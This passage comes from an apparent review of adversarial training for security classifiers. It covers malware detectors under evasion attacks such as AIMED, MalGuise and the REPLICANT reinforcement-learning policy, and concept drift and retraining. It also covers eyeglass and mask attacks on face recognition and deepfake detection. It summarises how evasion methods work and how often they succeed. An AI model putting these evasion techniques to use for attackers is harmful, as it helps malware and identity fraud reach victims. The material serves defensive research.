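Part of GreedyBlock's lead may be luck, because Lucas and colleagues trained 375 versions with different settings and picked the best by attacking them with the same 100 programs used for its final score. The older detectors in the table were also the best of their kind, but they were chosen from fewer candidates. A fresh set of programs would have given a fairer comparison.

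Testing also takes a lot of computing. Lucas and colleagues estimate that the attacks needed to check the 2023 detectors took about 17 days of computing per detector, and attacking all the GreedyBlock versions took several months. They built a predictor that estimates a detector's robustness from measurements that take less computing, such as how much small changes in the input affect its score. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.90 or higher with the results of the real attacks, where 1 is perfect. Using it to choose which detectors to attack saved between 50% and 80% of the computing. That would help a supplier who has to retrain often, but the predictor was trained on the same three attacks and may not work for others.

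### When cheap examples are enough

GreedyBlock's success seems to contradict Dyrmishi and colleagues, who found that training on unrealistic examples hardly helped a malware detector. They compared unrealistic attacks, which take little compute, with realistic ones on three tasks: detecting Windows malware, detecting botnet traffic and classifying short texts. For each task, they trained one copy of the model on an unrealistic attack and another on a realistic one, then tested both with the realistic attack.

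| Task | Accuracy under realistic attack, no hardening | After training on the cheap attack | After training on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
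| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |

For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which makes up to ten changes to a real program and runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still works. Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked only malware that the detector had caught, so the accuracies in the first row correspond to attack success rates of about 24%, 23% and 5%. Training on AIMED also raised the detector's ordinary accuracy from 90.6% to 91.2%.

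The low-compute attack in that row was PGD, the gradient search described in the previous section. The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that provides no gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD against a neural network with similar performance. That could have made the examples less useful for training the forest. But they also tried an attack that needs no gradients and preserves known relationships between features. For instance, it never lets the total number of imported functions fall below the number listed individually. Training on its examples slightly lowered accuracy under AIMED, to 75.75%, so passing such consistency checks was evidently not enough to make the examples useful.

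The botnet result was the opposite. Every PGD example broke at least one rule of real network traffic, yet training on them completely stopped the realistic attack, FENCE. PGD training also did less damage to ordinary performance. On the Virut data, the detector's AUC fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after PGD training and to 71.9% after FENCE training. The perfect score on Rbot means less than it seems, because that detector's AUC was only 63.5% before hardening, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

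For text, the attack that was easier to run misspelled words, and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. Training on misspellings gave some protection against the realistic attack, but less than training on synonyms did. Even after training on synonyms, the realistic attack succeeded more than half the time. Training on synonyms also helped against a second synonym attack, raising accuracy on offensive tweets from 18.5% to 45.0%, about the same level as against the attack used in training.

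### Direction, size and altered features

Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing the directions in which the low-compute attacks and the realistic attacks changed their inputs. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnet traffic, 0.89 and 0.92 for the two text collections they analysed, and only 0.39 for malware.

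The size of the changes differed even more. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the distance an attack moved an input by the distance to the nearest real example of the class the attacker wanted. On this measure, AIMED averaged 42.26, roughly two thousand times as much as the low-compute malware attacks, which averaged about 0.02. In the other two tasks, the low-compute attacks and the realistic ones differed by at most a factor of about four.

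The attacks on malware also differed in which features they changed. AIMED changed 266 features in every example, and many of its changes affected the features that record which system functions a program imports. PGD made small changes to nearly all the features, and the rule-respecting attack changed only features that count how often each byte value occurs. In the Neris botnet data, by contrast, PGD and FENCE made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from a particular network port.

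Training on more unrealistic examples did not make up for these differences. Raising the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 left accuracy under AIMED about the same, and training on four times as many misspelled texts brought no lasting gain. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small number of unrealistic examples does not help, using more computation to generate more of them will not help either.

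This explanation fits the results, but three tasks are too few to show which of the three properties matters most. The tasks also differed in the type of model and the form of training. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained the malware detector once on stored attacks, but generated new attacks throughout the training of the botnet detectors. This may explain some of the difference in results between the tasks.

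This would also explain the GreedyBlock results. Its altered files do not run, but they contain solid blocks of misleading bytes, as files altered by displacement or appending do. An older version of the method scattered the misleading bytes through the file. Training with that version protected less well against all three attacks, and the most robust detector it produced caught only 76% of ordinary malware. Apparently, a training example does not have to be a working program if it changes the detector's input in much the same way as a working attack.

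A developer therefore needs at least some realistic attacks, if only to check whether substitutes that are quicker to generate resemble them. Across the three tasks, realistic examples took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate as the substitutes. The ratio was under five for text and about eight for botnet traffic, so a developer could use realistic examples for those tasks. Malware had by far the highest ratio, and the ordinary substitutes failed there. Besides computing time, realistic malware attacks require someone who knows the file format to design changes that keep a program working, and isolated machines to run the attacks on so that the malware cannot infect the developer's own systems.

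### Hardening part of a commercial antivirus

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested a detector that an industrial partner used as a component of a widely known commercial antivirus. It works from reports of programs' behaviour, such as the files a program touched, the settings it changed and the commands it ran. An attacker therefore has to change what the program does, because appending unused bytes to the file would achieve nothing.

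Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use an attacker that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). At each step it chooses whether to add or replace an entry in the report, which of 13 categories to change, and what to put there. It continues until the detector classifies the malware as harmless or it reaches a limit of 1,000 or 2,000 changes. These limits are generous, since the average report has about 1,000 entries. The researchers then retrain the detector on the altered reports and let the attacker learn again, for 15 rounds.

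For the final test, a new attacker was trained from scratch against the hardened detector, using programs that had been kept aside. This is a much harder test than replaying old attacks, because the new attacker can look for weaknesses that adversarial training left behind.

| Training | Attack success with up to 1,000 changes | Attack success with up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
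|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The pattern was the same for a second version of the detector, which also identified the malware family. Before hardening, almost 100% of attacks succeeded, often with as few as 10 changes. Attack success fell to at most 0.5% after training with reinforcement learning, but stayed above 99% after gradient-based training. These figures support Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding on a different kind of detector.

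The method was practical only because Tsingenopoulos and colleagues altered the reports directly. Each run of a program takes 150 seconds, so full training on real altered programs would have taken about seven years on their equipment. Editing the reports took 45 hours. They kept related entries consistent, so a file renamed in one place was renamed everywhere, and they checked on a handful of real programs that malware could produce such changes. They point out that this favours defenders, who only need to know what report an altered program would produce, while an attacker has to build a working program.

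The success rate of zero in the final test applies only to an attacker limited to the same kinds of change as the one used in training. It could not remove entries or rewrite the malware's source code, although the malware's authors could do both. The malware also came from only three families, chosen because they show their malicious behaviour without an internet connection, so detection was easier than it would be on a customer's computer. That may be one reason why hardening did not reduce the detector's accuracy.

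Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a detector resists evasion with probability p exactly when the best possible attacker, limited to a given set of changes, succeeds with probability 1 − p. This follows almost directly from the definitions. Finding the best possible attacker is difficult, and reinforcement learning does not guarantee it. The 0% is therefore the success rate of the attacker they trained, and a better one might succeed more often.

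### Attackers who switch methods

All these experiments measure resistance to attacks that the researchers chose in advance. Real attackers can use any method that keeps their malware working, and they need only one to succeed.

In 2023, Lucas and colleagues ran a small test of whether adversarial training helps against attacks it did not include. They took the detector trained on all three attacks and tested it against a published tool that alters malware in other ways, such as renaming or adding sections of the file. It caught 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original detector. About half still got through, though the share of working malware that did so may have been somewhat lower, because some of the tool's changes occasionally break the program.

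*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* gives the clearest recent evidence that adversarial training against one attack can fail to protect against another. It tested a Windows malware detector designed to be updated regularly as malware changes. Before adversarial training, projected gradient descent (PGD) fooled the detector every time. MalGuise, a black-box attack that reroutes some of a real program's function calls through an added section containing do-nothing instructions, fooled it 13% of the time. Training on PGD cut PGD's success rate to as little as 3.2%, and training on MalGuise cut MalGuise's to 5.1% with little effect on ordinary detection. But PGD training gave no protection against MalGuise, and MalGuise training left the detector fully vulnerable to PGD.

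Adversarial training cut the success rate of PGD attacks from 100% to 3.2% and that of MalGuise attacks from 13% to 5.1%. The smaller improvement matters more to a buyer because MalGuise produces malware that someone could send. PGD changes only the features a detector extracts from a program, so its successes may not correspond to any real program. Adding altered versions of older malware to the training reduced MalGuise's success rate by less than two further percentage points, to 3.2%, but lowered malware detection by between 32% and 44% and brought a 76.8-fold training overhead.

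The type of detector can matter as much as the training. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors, all trained on the same data and none adversarially trained. They criticise earlier tests for running one attack at one strength, so they ran several black-box attacks, ranging from changing a few bytes to adding megabytes. They summarised the results as a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the detector kept catching the malware at every strength.

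Decision trees using the expert-designed EMBER features scored 0.80. MalConv, the detector that Lucas and colleagues hardened, scored 0.18, and all its certified versions scored lower. Another raw-byte network scored 0.79, so reading raw bytes is not always a handicap. Nobody has tested the hardened MalConv the same way, so it is unclear whether 173 days of adversarial training would raise its score to that of ordinary decision trees. A supplier starting from a fragile design should probably consider changing the design first.

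Most of these detectors also do only part of an antivirus product's work. Lucas and colleagues note that a detector that reads files without running them cannot detect a malicious component that the program downloads later. Another part of the product might. An attacker may also be able to avoid a well-hardened detector by fooling another part of the system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* argues for testing complete deployed systems for this reason. In Gmail, the security of the malware classifier depended partly on Magika, the file-type model mentioned earlier, which could be fooled by changing a few bytes of a file.

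## Does the protection last when attackers and software change?

New malware and new legitimate software appear every month, so suppliers have to keep updating their detectors. Each update can weaken the resistance a detector gained from adversarial training, and attackers can change their methods in the meantime.

### Concept drift

Concept drift is change over time in the harmful and harmless inputs a system receives. With malware, much of the change is deliberate. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, notes that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, presumably to see what gets caught. *Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021), a blog post by the security firm Sophos's AI research team, reports that a model trained on all the available data classifies the next week's files very well but struggles after six months.

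*REPLICANT*, published in August 2026, reports tests of seven Android malware detectors that were trained on apps from 2021 and not updated afterwards. On average, the detectors missed 35.6% of other malware from 2021, 63.8% from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. An app counted as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it, so some of the misses may be borderline cases. With a minimum of four engines, the detectors missed less malware, but the share they missed still rose from 15.6% for 2021 to 66.2% for 2023.

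One reason is that most Android detectors look only for features on a list that the developer fixed at training. Herzog and colleagues found that 85% of the distinct features in their test apps, such as function names and web addresses, did not appear in the training year, so a detector with a fixed list cannot detect any of them.

### Retraining and active learning

Suppliers can retrain on a schedule or only when a drift detector raises an alarm. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares both with never retraining. The most common alarms are based on the error rate, but this requires correct labels, which *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out usually arrive late. Attackers may also try to avoid triggering an alarm, and *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary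 Malware Detection* (2026) studies malware designed to keep drift signals low.

Labelling also takes a lot of work, because someone has to take a suspicious program apart or run it in isolation. Active learning reduces the work by sending human labellers only the samples about which the detector is least certain. If a detector flags everything it scores above 50%, the correct label for a file scored at 98% or 3% would probably change the detector little, whereas the label for a file at 52% could change which files it flags. The Android experiments described below simulate labellers who receive 400 apps a month, about one in twelve of the apps in the collection. Software can also label the samples it classifies with high confidence, but *ADAPT* (2025) found only modest gains from combining these automatic labels with active learning.

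A supplier also has to decide how much old data to keep using. AV-TEST, a testing institute, records about 450,000 new malware samples a day, so retraining on everything soon becomes impractical. Training only on new samples makes a model forget older ones, and Asadi and Han warn in *FreeMOCA* (2026) that this leaves "exploitable blind spots". Attackers can also exploit retraining by poisoning the labels that suppliers take from antivirus products, as *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) demonstrates.

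Even an update that improves a detector on average can let old threats back in. If an updated detector catches 40 old malicious files it used to miss but misses 30 it used to catch, its average on old malware improves, but 30 known threats can now get through. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call this security regression. In their tests of five update methods, up to 3–6% of previously detected malware got past the updated detector. Antivirus signatures would still stop exact copies of those files, but a slight modification can defeat a signature.

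Ghiani and colleagues reduced these regressions by up to half. During training, they penalized the new model when its output moved away from the old model's, with extra weight on samples the old model had classified correctly. Resistance to attack can regress in the same way. In experiments on image classifiers, *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that an update meant to make a model more robust could allow some previously harmless attacks to succeed.

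### An attacker that learns a method

The attack in the August 2026 paper, also called REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning to learn a policy, a general method that it can reuse on apps it has never seen. Many earlier attacks on Android detectors work out a separate solution for each malicious app. At each step, the policy either submits the app to the detector or adds another piece of code from a harmless app. The additions leave the malware's own functions intact. The attacker sees only the detector's verdict, without a score, so it learns the policy on a surrogate detector trained on different apps.

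The researchers tested the attack on seven detectors and three sets of features, with 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target. They used each code fragment's known effect on the features instead of building every altered app. They attacked only malware that all seven detectors caught. Without hardening, 78.8% of it evaded the target within twenty queries, which leaves little for query monitoring to detect. The evasion rate was 96.6% when the surrogate and the target had the same design and features, and 73.0% when they differed in design, features and training data.

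An attacker that chose at random from the same fragments still succeeded 59.4% of the time. Most of REPLICANT's success therefore comes from how easily added code changes these detectors' output, and its learned policy adds the other 19 percentage points.

The policy also transferred to the target much better than individual evasive apps did. When the researchers sent the target unchanged apps that had fooled the surrogate, only 43.3% got through. The policy did better because it could keep altering an app after the target rejected it. When the surrogate and the target shared the same design and features, the policy worked just as well even if they had been trained on data from different years. A supplier that trains its detector to recognise last year's evasive apps may therefore do little to stop the attacker who made them.

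Drift also makes it easier for attackers to get malware past an ageing detector that would otherwise catch it. REPLICANT succeeded with 70.0% of such malware from the year of the detector's training data, 78.7% from one year later, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three.

### Fifteen rounds of hardening

For adversarial training, the researchers gave the attacker full access to the detector, since a supplier attacking its own product would have that access. They extended the procedure that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had used on Windows malware, which had 15 rounds of attack and retraining. Each round started with a new attacker, and the researchers trained the detector on every altered app that evaded it while the attacker was learning. In trials with a fixed amount of attacker training, attackers produced far fewer new successes after five rounds, so the researchers doubled the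 training every five rounds.

They hardened a second set of detectors with APG, an older white-box attack that always adds the fragment that lowers the detector's score most. The table gives the success rates of both attacks against both sets.

| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT: REPLICANT succeeds | Trained on REPLICANT: APG succeeds | Trained on APG: REPLICANT succeeds | Trained on APG: APG succeeds |
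|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (linear) | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM (linear, designed to resist evasion) | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA (neural network, designed to resist evasion) | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC (neural network) | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
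| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Average | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, training on REPLICANT protected well against both REPLICANT and APG. In the Windows experiments of Lucas and colleagues, by contrast, a detector trained on one attack always remained vulnerable to another. But REPLICANT and APG use the same collection of code fragments and differ only in how they select from it, so they are much more alike than the Windows attacks were.

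Training on APG worked less well, apparently because APG keeps reusing a small group of fragments. A REPLICANT attacker tries many combinations while it learns, and the detector trains on all the ones that work. Some results were worse than the averages. APG still fooled HCC about half the time after either kind of training, and the linear SVM gained nothing from training on APG.

The researchers measured the effect on ordinary detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so a low value for either one pulls the score down. A detector with 90% precision and 70% recall has an F1 of about 79%.

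In the first month of testing, the average F1 was 80.4% without hardening, 77.3% after training on APG and 74.8% after training on REPLICANT. SecSVM lost the most, falling from 78.7% to 60.8% after training on REPLICANT. Over three years without updates, the detectors trained on REPLICANT did slightly better than the originals, averaging 29.5% compared with 26.7%, but a detector with either score needs replacing. The researchers attribute the small improvement to the variety that the altered apps added to the training data.

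### When the attacker finds more code to add

In all these tests, the attacker could use only the fragments that the defender had trained with. The researchers therefore repeated the hardening with half of the fragments and gave the attacker the rest in stages. REPLICANT fooled the detectors trained on it 8.7% of the time when limited to the defender's half, and 91.3% of the time with the full set. For the detectors trained on APG, the rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

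This is probably the most damaging result for adversarial training in the paper. The attacker needed only more harmless code of the kind it was already using, not a new technique, and any legitimate app is a potential source of that code. Defenders should collect more fragments too, but they can never be sure of having the ones an attacker will pick. At every stage, detectors hardened on REPLICANT were still less vulnerable to it than those hardened on APG, though by the end the difference was only about five percentage points.

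### Three years of updates

The researchers also followed the detectors from 2022 to 2024 under five maintenance policies. Under the "robust active learning" policy, each monthly update includes the 400 newly labelled apps and the results of one new round of attacks on that month's malware. The figures are averages over time.

| Maintenance | F1 | White-box attack succeeds | Black-box attack succeeds |
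|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening at the start, no updates | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening at the start, then active learning | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardening at the start, then robust active learning | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary active learning nearly doubled the F1 score but left the detectors almost as easy to fool as before. It also removed some of the protection from hardened detectors, presumably because each update trained them only on unaltered apps. Adding new attacks to the updates prevented most of that loss and lowered F1 by less than one percentage point compared with active learning alone.

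The 0.6% is probably too optimistic, because the attacker's policies were fixed. They came from the detectors' original training period and did not learn from the updates. The results for hardened detectors without updates show why this matters. The white-box attack fooled them only 0.1% of the time here, but 9.9% of the time in the earlier test. The two tests cover different periods, but a more likely reason for the gap is that the earlier attacker had trained against the hardened detectors and this one had not.

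Herzog and colleagues let the attacker adjust to each update, though their detectors had no adversarial training of this kind. Every month they updated each detector with 400 newly labelled apps and then ran APG against the new version. Among the existing detectors without a monotonic guarantee, APG succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against all but RAMDA, where it succeeded 64.4% of the time. Evidently, updating a detector frequently is not enough to protect it from an attacker who can adjust to each new version.

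In a further test, the attacker altered every malicious app from January 2022 onwards, so altered apps also reached the labellers. Some detectors learned a lot from these apps. APG's success rate against DRMD fell from 100% to 26.0%, without the supplier generating any attacks. But APG still evaded DREBIN, a linear detector, every time, and DREBIN's F1 score dropped to zero.

An attacker can also try to keep altered apps away from the labellers. Active learning selects samples the detector is uncertain about, so Herzog and colleagues had the attacker keep altering each app until the detector misclassified it with high confidence. That raised the success rate against HCC from 82.9% to 90.9%, but lowered it against DRMD to 20.7%. A supplier could counter this by also sending the labellers some randomly chosen apps, though that would leave fewer labels for the uncertain ones.

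MalSets, the monotonic detector that Herzog and colleagues designed, let no altered malware through in any of these tests. Its guarantee comes from its structure, which updates do not change, so the supplier does not have to renew it each month. On unaltered apps its F1 was 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for a similar detector without the guarantee, but this lower score seems to matter less once attacks are common. When the attacker altered all the malware, MalSets still scored 38.4%, while the other detector fell to 36.7%, or to 30.3% when the attacker also avoided the labellers. For malware that attackers disguise by adding code, a monotonic design may therefore be a better foundation than repeated hardening, though it still needs updates to recognise new malware.

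### Monthly hardening on Windows

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (April 2026) combined monthly updates with hardening in a Windows detector called AdvDA. AdvDA learns to represent old and new programs similarly, so that what it learns from plentiful old labels also applies to new malware. Each month for five months, the researchers updated the detector using labelled malware from March to May 2024 and 500 labelled files from the latest month, then tested it on the following month's malware. In a typical month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared in the previous month's data.

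Hardening detectors against PGD cut that attack's success rate to 3.2%, and hardening them against MalGuise cut its success rate to 5.1%, but neither kind of hardening reliably protected against the other attack. The researchers ran both attacks from scratch against each month's detector, so unlike the three-year results for REPLICANT, these figures account for an attacker who adapts to every update.

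The PGD result is also fragile. The 3.2% applies when the attack changes each input value by no more than the amount used in training. When the attack could change values by four times as much, it fooled the same detector 75.9% of the time. Training on the larger changes reduced that to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware, compared with 70.3% for the version without hardening.

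MalGuise's low starting success rate is due in large part to the detector's design. AdvDA converts each program into an image and analyses its overall structure, so a few local changes have little effect. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, the raw-byte detector. It is therefore unclear how much this kind of hardening would help a detector that started out more vulnerable.

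Hardening the detector against MalGuise using only the latest month's malware was worth the extra computing time. An update took 0.76 hours instead of 0.24 on one graphics card, with 30 parallel processes generating the attacks, and the detector still caught 70.0% of unaltered malware. The update took 18.4 hours when the detector also trained on altered versions of the older malware.

Most suppliers could manage eighteen hours of training once a month, although this study used only about 3,000 older malicious programs and a commercial collection would be far larger. The more serious problem is that the detector then caught only 31.3% of unaltered malware on average, which is too low a rate to accept in exchange for stopping two more attacks in every hundred.

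### What a maintenance schedule needs

A supplier that relies on adversarial training has to repeat it with every update. Each update needs recent samples with trustworthy labels, and new attacks that modify recent malware to evade the current version of the detector. The supplier also has to keep adding to the list of modifications these attacks can make, because the results for new code fragments suggest that a list even a year old could leave the detector nearly defenceless.

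Before releasing an update, the supplier should check that the detector still catches the malware and altered samples that the previous version caught. The supplier should then test the new version with an attacker trained against it and with at least one attack not used in the hardening. Any of these tests would find problems that an average score could miss.

If the standards that Taddeo and colleagues wanted required adversarial training only before deployment, a supplier could comply and then lose much of the protection through a few months of routine updates. The requirement would have to cover updated versions too, which would make compliance a continuing expense and much harder for an outside body to check.

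None of these studies tests robust active learning against an attacker who retrains after every update, as a determined attacker would. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017) gives some reason to worry. A detector retrained on the attack's output caught all of it, but caught hardly any once the attacker had retrained too. That experiment covered only one round of retraining on each side and used a much older detector. Robust active learning generates new attacks every month and might do better, but the supplier could still always be defending against the attacker's previous version.

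The researchers tested changes in attackers and changes in software separately, so it is also unknown how well monthly hardening would work if the attacker gained new modifications during the three years. The Android attacks only add code, so the results give little evidence about malware authors who rewrite their programs. No one in these studies has tried the method at the scale of a large antivirus company, where a month's updates might have to account for more than ten million new malicious files.

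## Does adversarial training help face recognition, phishing filters and network monitoring?

In the malware experiments, adversarial training worked when the training attack changed the detector's input much as a real attack would. The same seems to be true of other security tools, but attackers face different limits with each. Someone at a face-recognition gate can change only what the camera sees. A phisher can rewrite almost everything, provided the recipient still believes the message, and a network intruder has to send traffic that still carries out the attack.

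### The printed eyeglasses

Taddeo and colleagues argued that an attack could get past a face-recognition gate unnoticed, and gave the example of crafted eyeglasses from *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016). Sharif and colleagues printed patterned frames on photo paper, at about $0.22 a pair, and three of them wore the frames to fool two face-recognition models. One model recognised 10 people and the other 143. The researchers had full access to both models and took the photographs indoors, at a fixed distance from the camera.

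Some of the glasses were for dodging, in which the system only has to fail to recognise the wearer. Dodging would help someone on a watch list, and it worked in 80% to 100% of the photographs. Opening a door usually takes impersonation, in which the system mistakes the wearer for a particular authorised person. The researchers attempted six impersonations with randomly chosen targets. Four worked in at least 88% of the photographs, and the other two in about 16%.

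An operator can make impersonation harder by raising the confidence threshold for accepting a match. With a stricter threshold, the two weaker impersonations never worked, but the other four still succeeded in 48% to 100% of the photographs. The model also rejected about 8% of genuine photographs at that threshold.

Sharif and colleagues also fooled the models by changing the pixels in a digital image of the whole face by an average of only 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255. Nobody could do this in person, because printing and scanning a pattern alters its pixels by an average of 22.9, which would obscure such small changes. An attacker at a gate therefore has to make large changes to a small area.

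### Training on rectangles

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) prepares a model for small changes to every pixel, whereas eyeglass attacks make large changes to a small part of the image. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested how well this training protected a model that recognised ten people. Under strong eyeglass attacks, even the most robust version was right less than 40% of the time. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was below 70%, compared with about 99% before adversarial training.

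PGD training worked against PGD but failed against a different attack, which it had not prepared the model for. When PGD changed each pixel by up to 8, one PGD-trained model still recognised 74% of the faces, while the original model recognised none.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained the model on a different attack. Their software searches for the position where a grey rectangle would disrupt the model most, then fills the rectangle with a misleading pattern. In the face experiments, the rectangles covered about 10% of the image. The table shows the share of faces each model recognised when the attacker added a square patch with a misleading pattern.

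| Share of image the patch covers | No hardening | PGD training | Randomized smoothing | Rectangle training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no attack) | 99.3% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 48.3% | 62.0% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 36.3% | 97.8% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 28.9% | 33.8% | 97.2% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 24.7% | 81.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 19.0% | 16.0% | 24.2% |

PGD training was worse than no hardening against the smallest patch. Rectangle training protected the model well until the patch was about twice the size of the training rectangles, and it did not reduce accuracy on unaltered faces. It may reduce accuracy in other tasks, since the most robust version for road signs lowered accuracy on unaltered signs from 98.7% to 92.5%.

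Rectangle training also worked much better than PGD training against the eyeglasses, although a rectangle does not look like glasses. Evidently the training attack does not have to match the real one's shape exactly, as long as it makes the same kind of change.

The researchers simulated all these attacks by pasting glasses and patches onto digital images. A real attack should be harder, because printing errors, lighting and the angle of the head can interfere with it. But a real gate would usually have to recognise far more than ten people.

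### Face masks

Two of the same researchers, Tong and Vorobeychik, later helped show the limits of rectangle training. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) used it to harden five face-recognition systems, each trained to recognise 100 people. They then simulated dodging attacks with eyeglasses, stickers and cloth masks printed with a grid of colours. The mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five systems.

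Size may be part of the reason, since a mask covers much of the lower face and rectangle training had already failed against patches that covered a quarter of the image. But size can't explain everything, because one system, FaceNet, showed the opposite pattern. Rectangle training cut the success rate of mask attacks on it from 100% to 24%, but gave considerably less protection against glasses and stickers. A supplier can't assume that results for one model will hold for another, even with the same training method.

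Tong and colleagues also measured how much knowing the system helps an attacker. Before hardening, the eyeglasses attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time when the attacker knew everything about the model, 26% to 90% when the attacker knew only its design, and 3% to 28% when the attacker knew only its training data. Keeping the training data secret therefore gives limited protection if the supplier uses a published design.

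These figures are for systems that learn a fixed list of people. Many gates instead compare a visitor's face with a stored photograph, so the operator can add new staff without retraining the model. On two systems of this kind, glasses designed without any knowledge of the model still prevented recognition 54% and 79% of the time. Neither study tested rectangle training on such systems.

Physical attacks remain practical against newer models. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch that fooled ArcFace, a modern model, when someone wore it. The black-box attack used only the model's output scores.

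### Deepfakes at remote identity checks

Banks and other services often check a customer's identity through a phone or computer camera. An attacker can bypass the camera and feed the service a video in which software has replaced the attacker's face with someone else's. The attacker then controls every pixel again, so the small changes that are impractical at a gate become a realistic threat.

Detectors without hardening can fail almost completely against adversarial changes to their input. In *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025), an attack using projected gradient descent (PGD) lowered the accuracy of the strongest existing deepfake detector in the comparison from 83.9% to 1.75%.

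PGD training should suit this task better than it suits gates. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested it on five detectors, using PGD, a one-step attack and an attack designed for deepfake detectors. They trained the detectors on one collection of images and tested them on that collection and another. Deceptive images made up a fifth of the training data. The table gives average attack success rates. "Same design" means the attacker prepared the images on a model with the same design as the target.

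| Training | Same collection, same design | Same collection, different design | New collection, same design | New collection, different design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD only | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, prepared on all five designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Hardening worked very well on images from the collection used in training, but on the new collection attacks succeeded slightly more often than before. A few versions with less varied training lowered the attack success rate there, but the lowest rate was still 48.9% when the designs differed. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned to recognise the particular traces that the attacks left on the training images.

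Before hardening, the detectors also did worse on unattacked images from the new collection, with an average AUC of 79.8%, compared with 95.4% on the familiar images. The success rates appear to count every attacked image that the detector got wrong, so some of these errors might have happened without the attack. Training on all three attacks and all five designs raised the AUC on the new collection's unattacked images to 82.9%, so a supplier that tested only unattacked images would have thought the hardened detectors were better there.

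Even the 1.1% is optimistic, because the researchers prepared the test attacks on the original detectors, so the hardened ones never faced an attacker who had adjusted to the hardening. Detectors trained on only two of the three attacks still failed against the third 30% to 36% of the time, even with familiar images and the same design.

### Asking the customer to move

A service can also make attacks harder by asking the customer to turn their head, smile or cover part of their face. The face-swapping software then has to produce unusual images in real time, which may contain more visible errors. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 108 live sessions with six people and two face-swapping tools, using an existing detector, UCF, without retraining it.

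Random gestures raised the detector's AUC from 87.8% to 98.8%. The complete system missed 2 of the 72 attacks but rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. At that rate, a bank would turn away many real customers. Against one of the face-swapping tools, covering the face lowered the AUC from 91.0% to 84.0%. This may be because the tool had a setting that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face, but Firc and colleagues did not test it with the setting off, so they could not confirm the cause.

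The attackers in these sessions did not add deceptive pixel changes to their videos. Serrano and colleagues fooled five detectors, including UCF, with such changes, so the gestures might help less against an attacker who also added them.

Commercial products vary widely in how well they detect even simpler tricks, such as holding a printed photograph or a mask up to the camera. In a US Department of Homeland Security test covered in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only 1 of 12 products that examine an image, and 3 of 6 that ask the user to do something, met the limit for missed attacks. One of the six caught every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

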